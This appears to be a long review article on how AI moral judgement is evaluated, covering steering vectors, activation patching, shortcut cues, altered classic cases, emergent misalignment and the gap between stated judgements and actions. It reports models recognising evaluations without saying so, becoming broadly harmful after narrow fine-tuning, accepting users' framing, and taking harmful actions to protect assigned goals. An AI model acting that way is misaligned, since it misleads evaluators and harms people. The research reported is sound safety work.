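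For each foundation, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them in the style of an existing psychological test, and human experts checked them. A matching control set described breaches of social convention. Subtracting the average activations for the control set from those for the care scenarios, for example, gives a care vector. Both sets describe people behaving badly in similarly structured sentences, so the subtraction should cancel what they have in common.

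To test whether the vectors capture anything people recognise, the researchers measured how far the activations for Reddit posts lay along each one. In every base model, posts people had labelled with a foundation scored higher on average than non-moral baseline posts, but the groups overlapped heavily. For authority, the easiest foundation to separate, a labelled post outscored a baseline post about 61% of the time in the median base model. The figure for loyalty was 56%, where chance would give 50%. These figures come from the layer where the separation was greatest.

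The vectors therefore pick up something that human readers also see, and the models learned it in pretraining. But this is a much weaker claim than the paper's, which describes the models' moral concepts as "isomorphic to human judgment". The paper also claims that models separate morality into irreducible dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models.

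The steering test used a questionnaire on which the model rates statements from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated each average rating from the model's probabilities for the five answers. They repeated this while adding a vector, in either direction, of up to 20% of the typical activation size. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for the foundation matching the vector rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added.

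The changes were modest. The paper gives a slope of 1.42 for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the strongest push moves a rating by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The base version's slope of 0.41 corresponds to 0.08 points. Fine-tuning increased the change from 0.03 to 0.52 points in Mistral 7B, but made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. In the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the care vector had nearly six times the effect of the authority vector.

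In the four models for which they used autoencoders, Yu and colleagues also steered along the sum of the ten autoencoder features closest to each vector. This worked better than steering along the original vector in 17 of 20 comparisons. In another test, steering along a vector from authority to care changed answers to a separate questionnaire about basic values. They moved in the direction psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases. Political self-placement moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models.

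To check for side effects, the researchers gave steered models a general knowledge test, MMLU. Within the 20% limit, steering lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points with the vectors and 3.45 with the features. At 40%, one model's score fell by 5.2 points. The researchers did not measure changes in bias, toxicity or willingness to refuse requests, which would matter more to anyone planning to use such a model.

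Two choices make the steering results look better than they are. For each model and foundation, the researchers searched all the layers for the one with the steepest well-fitting slope, then reported the slope from the same answers they had used to choose the layer. They also judged each vector by its effect on its own foundation's rating, so a care vector that made the model agree more strongly with every statement in the questionnaire would have passed.

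### What a vector shares with its neighbours

Xu and Sun (2026) tested for this kind of overlap with two ethical theories, Kant's duty-based ethics and utilitarianism, in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built a vector for each theory by subtracting a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to apply the theory. They then used the vectors to steer three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new dilemmas. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

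Telling a model to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1 point. By contrast, swapping the Kantian vector for the utilitarian one changed each score by a few hundredths of a point at most, and sometimes both vectors produced the same answer word for word. Weak steering doesn't explain this, because vectors at twice their natural length still moved both scores in the same direction.

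The cause is how the researchers built the vectors. An instruction to apply Kant's theory differs from a neutral one both in asking for a theory and in which theory it asks for. The two vectors can be written as *s* + *d* and *s* − *d*, where *s* is what they share and *d* is what separates them. In these models, *d* made up only 5–8% of a vector's squared length, as it would if the vectors were (10, 2.5) and (10, −2.5). The "Kantian" vector therefore mostly represented a request for some ethical theory. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can work when the targets share less.

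*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) compared random directions in a Qwen model's internal activity with one that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. Steering the model along that direction shifted the scores behind its moral verdicts about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions did. This rules out the possibility that any push of the same size would have the same effect, but a neighbouring concept could still be responsible, which a comparison with random directions can't detect.

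Patching experiments suggest a similar overlap in the parts of the network that produce verdicts. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and copied each head's output for one phrase into the model's processing of the other. In each of 14 open models, they picked the ten heads whose copied outputs changed moral answers the most.

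The researchers then tested the same heads on judgements that have little to do with morality, such as whether a shortcut is risky, a remark is rude or a conclusion lacks evidence. Five people had rated the phrases without knowing which category each belonged to. When the prompt included the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for both kinds of judgement (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter in both cases.

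The autoencoder features that seemed moral did even worse. Most of them responded much more to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt than to what the phrase was about.

When asked, these models identified the standard relevant to a question 81–92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for the moral category weakened moral preferences by 2–11%. This fits with the separate directions that Yu and colleagues found, but most of the verdict seems to come from machinery that evaluates conduct of any kind. Auditors therefore probably can't isolate a moral module and inspect it separately, at least in models of this size.

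### Patching a bias acquired in fine-tuning

Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Most people lean towards saying that he killed them intentionally. If the gadget will instead help babies, and Bill cares just as little, people are much less inclined to say that he helped them intentionally. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe.

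In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested whether three open models rate harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. They used 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones, and asked each model 283 times how intentional each side effect was, from 0 to 10. The gap, which is the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for helpful ones, was 3.15 in an earlier study of 22 people.

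| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Smallest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The first two columns are good evidence that fine-tuning produced most of the effect. The effect also appeared in smaller models, and in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07.

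To find where the effect arises, the researchers ran each scenario through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each model. They then replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's and let the fine-tuned version finish, repeating this for every layer. In each model, replacing the activations at some layer almost eliminated the gap, and they conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of middle-to-late layers.

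The patch replaces too much to support that conclusion. Activations at a layer carry forward the results of all the layers before it, so replacing them discards everything that fine-tuning had changed up to that point. With the patch at layer 11, Llama is in effect a pretrained model for its first 11 layers and a fine-tuned one for the rest. The result shows that the bias depends on something fine-tuning changed at or before that layer. Testing a single layer would mean replacing only what that layer adds. The gap would also be zero if the patched model rated all the scenarios alike, and the paper reports the gap after patching but not the two average ratings behind it.

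The side effects fit this reading, since the patch appears to have undone a good deal of fine-tuning along with the bias. Raimondi and colleagues report losses of around 1% on four standard tests, but that figure is an average of larger gains and losses. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, most of the way back to the pretrained model's 42.6%. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 64.4%, close to its pretrained 63.4%.

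Patching also made the models' judgments less like people's. This is an improvement only if the Knobe effect is a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether it is.

### Pushing a feature and using it

All the steering results so far face a more basic objection. Steering can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use, much as someone can move a clock's hands without touching the mechanism that drives them. Che and Li (2026) developed a set of tests for this objection in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. Their cases are not moral ones, but they examine the same inference.

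The tests use only values that a feature takes on real prompts. Suppose a model picks Patient A in 80% of cases when A is younger and in 30% of otherwise identical cases when A is older, a natural difference of 50 points. Installation copies the feature's value from the younger-A prompts into the older-A ones. If the model then picks A 35% of the time, installation has reproduced 5 of the 50 points, a fraction of 0.10. In removal, the researcher copies the older-A value into the younger-A prompts and measures how much of the difference disappears. In a rescue test, the researcher disturbs an earlier layer, restores only the feature's original value, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

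Che and Li applied the tests to a published autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active when a prompt contains a name unfamiliar to the model. Steering with this feature raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, but this kind of steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activations. When the researchers instead set the feature to a high but natural value, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to a value higher than any seen on real prompts raised the share by 12 points.

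The table shows the fraction of the natural difference that each test accounted for. "Direction" here means a difference between the average activations for known names and those for unknown names.

| What the researchers tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for singular and plural subjects, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
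| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The grammar features show that the tests can succeed. The Llama direction is nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but the behaviour hardly depends on it, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Gemma shows the opposite pattern, where the behaviour depends on the direction but the direction is not enough to produce it.

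Backups of this kind also make ablation hard to interpret. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. Some autoencoder features responded very strongly to particular names, and removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name. But the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly with 15 such features removed at once. The features that responded most selectively tended to have weaker effects. When Munigety changed the wording, some features kept responding but lost much of their influence on the answer, which is a concern for anyone who plans to use a feature as an alarm.

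By these tests, Yu and colleagues have shown that their vectors can control a model's questionnaire answers, but not that the model uses them when it answers unaided. Their 20% limit makes the steering much weaker than the kind Che and Li criticise, but activations may normally vary along a care vector by much less than 20% of their total size, so the strongest steering could still be unnatural. Liga and colleagues have better evidence about what models use, because they copied activation values between matched prompts and also removed the heads to measure what the models lost.

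### When a feature's label is wrong

Even if the model does use a feature, the researcher may have misunderstood what the feature does. Researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried many strengths, combinations of features, and random directions of the same size.

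One feature in Gemma 2 2B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements in which a model stresses that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such statements in 97% of its answers to open-ended questions about its interests. When the researchers steered against the feature, the share fell to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, and the text remained fluent. The label was based on the text where the feature is usually active, and it covered only part of the feature's effect.

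Features can also have a joint effect that testing them one at a time doesn't reveal. In a small Qwen model, suppressing any one of three features at moderate strength left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three produced text laid out like a recipe with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This kind of breakdown appeared in 7 of 72 answers to a range of prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount.

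The feature labels in the moral foundations study are open to similar doubts. GPT-5.1 proposed them, and people trained in the theory checked them and corrected about 8%. After those corrections, a feature for mentions of assistants, illustrated by a passage about an assistant professor, is still labeled "authority", and a feature for the quality of scientific evidence is still labeled "fairness". Steering with ten features at once can still raise an authority rating, but that doesn't show that each feature is labeled correctly.

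Jørgensen and Hansen partly defend autoencoders. On AxBench, an influential 2025 benchmark, steering with autoencoder features had performed worse than several simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the problem was the features' labels, which a language model had written. They instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each feature to the tag it best predicted. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

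Steering Gemma 2 9B through features with these labels worked about as well as low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning, but less well than a plain instruction in the prompt. The features mostly produced the topics their labels named. This held even when the researchers did not screen features for their effect on the output, so labels based only on correlation were good guides to the effects of steering.

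This answers the complaint about labels well, but not Che and Li's objection. A correctly named feature that makes a model write about baseball when strongly amplified may play little part when the model writes about baseball without intervention. The tags also covered subjects such as sports and cooking, where it is easy to tell whether a text is on topic. Nobody has a comparable supply of tags for "treats the patients fairly". Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of controlled damage, more useful for research than in a product.

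### Larger models and longer cases

These experiments require access to a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Most of the moral studies therefore use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest has only 70 billion. The prompts are also short, and Liga and colleagues used phrases of a few words. Yu and colleagues measured probabilities for a single rating. Xu and Sun are unusual in scoring full written answers.

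Developers can study their own frontier models. Munigety describes a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to three Claude models, the most recent of which was Opus 4.6. One network describes an activation in ordinary language, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. In an audit before Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions revealed that the model recognized it was being tested (evaluation awareness) in cases where it had not said so in its output. However, the descriptions also include false claims about the text the model was reading, and like a probe, they show only what the activations contain.

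Researchers have also begun to steer models away from evaluation awareness, hoping to see how they behave when they don't suspect a test. Xu and Sun warn that such a steering vector could work through a related disposition, as their Kantian vector did. If it made a model less cautious, for example, an evaluator might mistake the reduced caution for the model's true behaviour.

Longer texts are also harder to test, because information about a patient can be spread over thousands of tokens, and changing it at one position may miss much of its effect. In Che and Li's experiments on refusal, resetting a refusal direction at one layer and one token reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. A researcher who edited one mention of a patient's age in a long medical file and saw no change in the verdict could wrongly conclude that age played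 no part.

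## Why reliance on learned patterns can produce unforeseen outcomes

Nobody can yet trace how a frontier model gets from a long medical file to a verdict, so a hospital mostly has to judge a model by its answers to test cases. A model can get nearly all of those right by relying on a pattern that stops working when the model is used in the hospital.

### How a good test score can hide a bad cue

Suppose a developer trains a model to advise whether doctors should override parents who refuse treatment for their child. The harm the child would suffer without treatment should matter most. In the training cases, however, parents who refuse life-saving treatment nearly always give a religious reason, while those who refuse minor treatment nearly always give some other reason. Training strengthens whatever leads to the approved answer, so it teaches the model to respond to the parents' religion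 as readily as to the danger to the child.

If the test cases come from the same textbooks as the training cases, they contain the same coincidence, and a model that bases its advice on the parents' religion will pass. It will then give bad advice in the hospital when religious parents refuse only a minor treatment or non-religious parents refuse chemotherapy.

Say that religion points to the right answer in 95% of test cases and 60% of hospital cases. A model that always follows this cue scores 95% on the test and 60% in the hospital, although nothing in the model has changed. More generally, if the model is right whenever the cue is right, then

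accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the cue points to the right answer, and *q* is how often the model follows the cue when it points to a wrong one. A model that follows a wrong cue only half the time (*q* = 0.5) scores 97.5% on the test and 80% in the hospital.

Suppose a second model responds to the danger to the child but makes random mistakes 5% of the time. It also scores 95% on the test, and it keeps that score in the hospital. In a test of 500 cases, the cue is wrong in 25. The first model gets all 25 wrong and the second gets about 24 right, so comparing them on those cases shows a difference that doesn't appear in their overall scores. But an evaluator has to suspect that a model relies on the cue before they can pick out those cases.

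Most published tests make these outcomes harder to foresee. A survey by Snoswell and colleagues found that evaluations mostly use prepackaged cases that highlight the morally relevant features. Seth Lazar, a co-author, points out in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that whoever summarizes a real situation in under 500 words has already picked out most of what matters.

### The facsimile problem

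Haas and colleagues call a version of this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) treats it more as a fault in the model, which may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The first description is more useful to an evaluator, because a model that reasons well may give the same excellent answer to a famous dilemma as one that has memorised the literature.

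Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that a model has not seen before, designed so that the familiar-looking answer is wrong. UAB Reporter mentions one of their examples, in which an infertile man's father donates sperm for artificial insemination, making the man the half-brother of the child he is raising. The donor and the mother are not related and don't have sex, but the case sounds like incest because it involves a father, his son's wife and a pregnancy. A model that condemns the arrangement as incest has responded to that resemblance, though someone could still object that the arrangement will confuse the child or strain the family.

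*Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford course, presents a similar case in two versions. In one, the man's father insists on sexual intercourse with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent and full disclosure. A model that condemns both versions is probably reacting to what they have in common. Because the versions differ in intercourse, secrecy and consent, a model that answers both sensibly could be relying on any of the three.

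A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real problem because the case looks routine. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), an infertile couple considers using sperm from the wife's brother, which would make the child's genetic parents brother and sister. One of the best-performing models in the study approved of the plan and encouraged it. Changing "wife's" to "husband's" would remove the problem while leaving the rest of the case the same. This is one answer from one model, and the study acknowledges that such lapses may be infrequent, but relying on resemblance to familiar cases would produce this kind of failure.

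Haas and colleagues also propose changing many details of each case, some morally relevant and some not, so that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. They would repeat the questions in different wordings and formats, because rewording a question often reverses a model's verdict.

### Familiar cases with one fact changed

Researchers can separate a cue from the feature it usually accompanies by taking a famous case and changing the fact that made it famous. Soffer and colleagues did this with medical ethics cases and puzzles in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where several of them work, describes two of the cases.

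The first is an old puzzle about a boy who is hurt in a car accident with his father. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is his mother, which many people fail to consider. The researchers rewrote the puzzle to say outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. In the second, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

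These examples suggest that the models were recalling the familiar version, but careless reading could also cause such mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) has better evidence that recall is responsible. It tested nine leading models on real riddles and on matching questions that sound like riddles but have a literal answer. All nine did worse on the literal questions.

The more thoroughly a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the worse it did on the literal version (odds ratio 0.76). For a model that would otherwise get 80% right on both, one step up the memorisation scale would correspond to about 85% on the riddle and 75% on the literal version. Careless reading should lower both scores, so it doesn't explain why they move in opposite directions.

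Several other studies found a similar drop:

- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones.
- In *MORABLES* (2025), models had to identify the moral of a fable. Altering the fables lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 significantly. Memorisation may be one reason, but both models also relied heavily on the beginning or end of the story.
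- *MedEinst* (2026) reports that frontier models are highly accurate on ordinary diagnostic cases but remain severely prone to statistical shortcuts when the evidence is altered to favour a different disease.

Models' moral ratings can also stay nearly the same when a small change reverses the morality of a case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios matched people's, then reworded the scenarios slightly. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. Ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini changed least. All four models tested were old or small, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

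### How newer models do

Some of the drop in models' scores on altered problems comes from how the problems were altered. *GSM-Symbolic*, an influential study, found that adding irrelevant details to math word problems sharply lowered models' scores. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on LessWrong, repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The large drop reappeared only when the test included problems in which the added detail might reasonably affect the answer, and it was much smaller without them.

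Similarly, twelve frontier models scored low on RIET Lab's 2026 test of moral argument, and the lab attributes a large share of this to the output format and the framing of the task. These explanations don't excuse the transfusion error, because a statement that the parents have consented is hardly ambiguous, unlike many of the sentences added to stories about quarrels.

Newer models also seem much better at ignoring irrelevant detail. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues found that several models did worse than people when the important features were mixed with irrelevant detail. Lazar's group has since built a larger test, with 1,000 cases selected from more than 4,000. The models list the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with irrelevant details, an unrelated chat or deliberate distractions added. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, the additions made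 little difference to the lists, except that a very small model with 0.5 billion parameters did much worse. Lazar concludes that spotting moral features in short texts seems basically solved, but he says the test may be too easy to reveal differences between good models.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) explains why it compares a model's own answers before and after an irrelevant change. If one model grades another, the evaluator must already know that the grader is good at spotting moral features, and the comparison avoids this requirement. However, a model that relied on the wrong cue would also give stable answers if the change left that cue in place. In the altered classics, the new detail is relevant and contradicts the version the model learned. *The Riddle Riddle* suggests that such details were still causing mistakes in leading models in 2026.

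### Stories told before the question

Models can also pick up a pattern from the conversation. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models long, bleak stories about bullying, betrayal and corruption, then asked them standard moral questions from MMLU. Accuracy fell by 12% to 31% on average, and it fell most on ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people.

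In one illustration, a student asks an AI counsellor what to do about classmates who mock him. Normally the counsellor would suggest talking to a teacher or parent. After the bleak stories, it answers that most people only watch from a distance and that it may be safer to stop expecting help. The reply breaks no safety rule, so a filter that looks for forbidden content would let it through.

Yu and colleagues think the models keep their output coherent with the preceding text. This fits how pretraining works, since a cynical story usually continues in a cynical tone, and learning this helps a model predict the next words. Distraction by long text can't fully explain the results, because different kinds of story had different effects. Stories of abandonment made models more fatalistic, while stories of corruption made them more distrustful of institutions. First-person stories also had a stronger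 effect than third-person ones.

The result seems to conflict with Lazar's finding that an unrelated chat doesn't stop models from identifying moral features. Both can be true if a model identifies the same features after a bleak story but weighs them differently. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

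### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than the developer intended, because the same examples fit more than one lesson. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks answered with insecure code, and the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced the same effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned some copies on 6,000 of Betley's insecure coding examples and others on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then asked the models 320 questions designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice. Finally, they fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code. The table shows average harmfulness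 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training examples | Before | After bad examples | After corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Each score uses the worst of ten answers, so it measures how harmful a model can be when provoked rather than how often it is harmful. The wrong trivia answers used in training contain no insults or dangerous advice. One hypothesis is that the training brings out a general "evil persona". The model could learn to get trivia wrong, but it could also learn to be an assistant that harms people, because the training examples are consistent with both. A developer who tested the model only on trivia would miss the change.

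Training on correct trivia answers repaired the models less than their stated preferences suggested. When asked what they would prefer to do, they rarely chose harmful options, with an average score of 0.09, but their actual answers to provocative questions still scored 0.43. The largest model recovered best, with its score falling from 0.80 to 0.18, and the two smaller ones accounted for most of the remaining harm.

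In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind described training meant to improve a model's moral judgement. They started from the idea that a model that argues better will also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that, as formalised, no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred.

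The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When people strongly preferred one of two human-written arguments and the model chose the same one in both orders, it agreed with them 93% of the time. The researchers then tested the trained model on other moral questions:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
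| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its judgement did not improve. Of the stylistic changes the researchers tracked, the use of words such as "must" and "should" was most strongly associated with the reward. These words often accompany a firm conclusion but don't make it correct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the result "decisive but pliable". They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to rely on the easiest available premise, which is whatever the user has just said.

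Putting four selected examples in the prompt, without any training, produced an even more lopsided result. Verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. The experiment used one small model and trained it only once in each set-up, so the size of the effects may not carry over to larger models. Two variants of the training did show the same split between consistency and judgement. A hospital that checked only whether verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have thought the model had improved.

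### In defence of learned patterns

A model can learn the features that matter from text. In the example of the refusing parents, religion was a good cue only because the training cases were so alike. Adding a few hundred cases in which non-religious parents refuse chemotherapy would make religion a poor cue, and a model trained on them would be more likely to track the danger to the child. Pretraining uses a huge variety of text, much of which explains why people think an act is wrong. Researchers have also found moral directions inside open models, which is some evidence that models learn more than isolated phrases.

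People also rely on learned patterns. The original surgeon puzzle works because many people assume that a surgeon is a man. A doctor who has seen a hundred similar cases recognises the next one before reasoning about it, and is usually right. But colleagues know many of the mistakes that people tend to make and can look out for them, whereas few would think to check whether an adviser had noticed that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion.

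The most detailed defence of current models is *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, in which Zhu and Lazar re-examine the low scores on MoReBench. They divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these, and recommending an action that fits. They attribute much of the poor performance to the benchmark's design.

Models that wrote their own rubrics covered most of the experts' points, so Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only one side had listed. They chose 100 cases where the experts' rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points. Across eleven models, they counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in an expert's.

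Much of the models' lead over the experts in unique points consists of advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The models made 3,388 unique points labelled as practical wisdom or epistemic humility, while the experts made 827. The counts were close for consequences, duties and roles combined, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the experts. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as substantive moral considerations.

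In 5,181 pairs of criteria, an expert and a model had made the same or nearly the same point. The same answers met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the expert's version 81.4%. The experts' versions often added conditions, such as asking for a solution that was both "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the rewriting that raised the models' scores.

This is good evidence that the original scores understated what the models could do, but it is less clear that the new scores measure moral reasoning. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about morality almost as well as frontier ones, or criteria this general are too easy to satisfy. The original criteria hardly separated these two models either (69.7 and 70.2), so the benchmark may never have measured what distinguishes them. Zhu and Lazar say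 that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis, and that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that training can reward a cue that only accompanies the right answer, and that the cue can fail in a new setting. In the Cosmos Institute essay, Lazar calls unfamiliar settings the Achilles heel of machine learning. His group has found signs of the problem. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each statement clearly better than the one before, and had models choose between these and other, fixed statements. A model with coherent values should choose a statement more often as it gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had only been pretrained. They were more coherent on topics close to their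 later training than on others. Lazar suspects that the character a model gets from its developers may not extend far beyond the situations they trained it on, but his group has not yet tested this.

The dispute is over the middle premise, that current models' moral verdicts rest on patterns that only accompany the relevant features. Zhu and Lazar show that the relevant considerations are available to the models, and Lazar's distraction test shows that models can still find them among irrelevant details. Neither result shows that those considerations decide the verdict. The altered cases show that a familiar pattern sometimes decides the answer instead, but the strongest evidence for this in leading models comes from riddles and diagnoses, and the moral examples are few or involve older models.

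The same model probably relies on learned patterns for some verdicts and not for others. A model that correctly ignores an irrelevant chat may still misjudge the transfusion case. A hospital can't settle this for its own patients with a general benchmark, but it can write cases in which religious parents refuse a trivial treatment and non-religious parents refuse a vital one, and check which refusals the model would override.

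## Whether models act on the judgements they state

A model could pass all of the hospital's test cases and still behave differently when it has work to do. In a test case, the model reads a few sentences describing a moral problem and gives a verdict. An agent that manages a transplant clinic's appointments has patients' files, a booking system, a target for the number of operations and a manager who wants the list finished. Its instructions don't mention that moving one appointment will make another patient lose a place in the queue. The test cases check only whether the model judges a problem correctly, but to act well the agent also has to notice the problem and act on its judgement, even if that means, for example, missing the target.

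*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses matched scenarios to measure the difference between what a model judges to be wrong and what it does. The model first judges an action as an observer, then faces the same situation as the agent. For example, if a model judged 80 of 100 actions to be wrong but took 20 of those 80 as the agent, the gap would be 25%. The noise floor could account for part of such a gap.

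Stated judgements and actions have to be compared in matching scenarios, because a model can score well on one set of questions and behave badly in an unrelated task without contradicting itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" once models work as autonomous agents. But it cites models that score well on judgement benchmarks and then act destructively in separate stress tests. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes a closer comparison by keeping the conflict the same and changing the form of the response. Models took the harmful action more often when they acted through a software tool than when they chose between two stated options.

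### Values in a questionnaire and in choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models reported with the options they chose in everyday dilemmas. The reported values came from a standard psychological questionnaire, which asks people how much they resemble briefly described characters. It covers ten values, including benevolence, security, achievement and tradition.

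The dilemmas came from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships or ethics. For each post, two models each wrote one possible action per value, and the researchers arranged the 20 actions into five four-option questions. A model that often picked the options written for security scored high on security. For comparison, 47 people answered the questionnaire and more than 100 of these questions.

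The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huang and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. The models' choices matched people's average choices almost perfectly (0.99), and their questionnaire answers matched people's nearly as well (0.91). Since the questionnaire and dilemma scores differ in much the same way for both groups, part of the gap probably comes from the measures themselves. For example, someone who cares more about other people than about security can sensibly choose the cautious option for a pension. The correlation of 0.32 is also very imprecise because it is based on only ten values.

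The study also shows that the models' accuracy depends on the form of the question. When the researchers named a value and asked which option matched it, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When they told the models to act as a person who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell. The largest drop was 6.6 points, for one value in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

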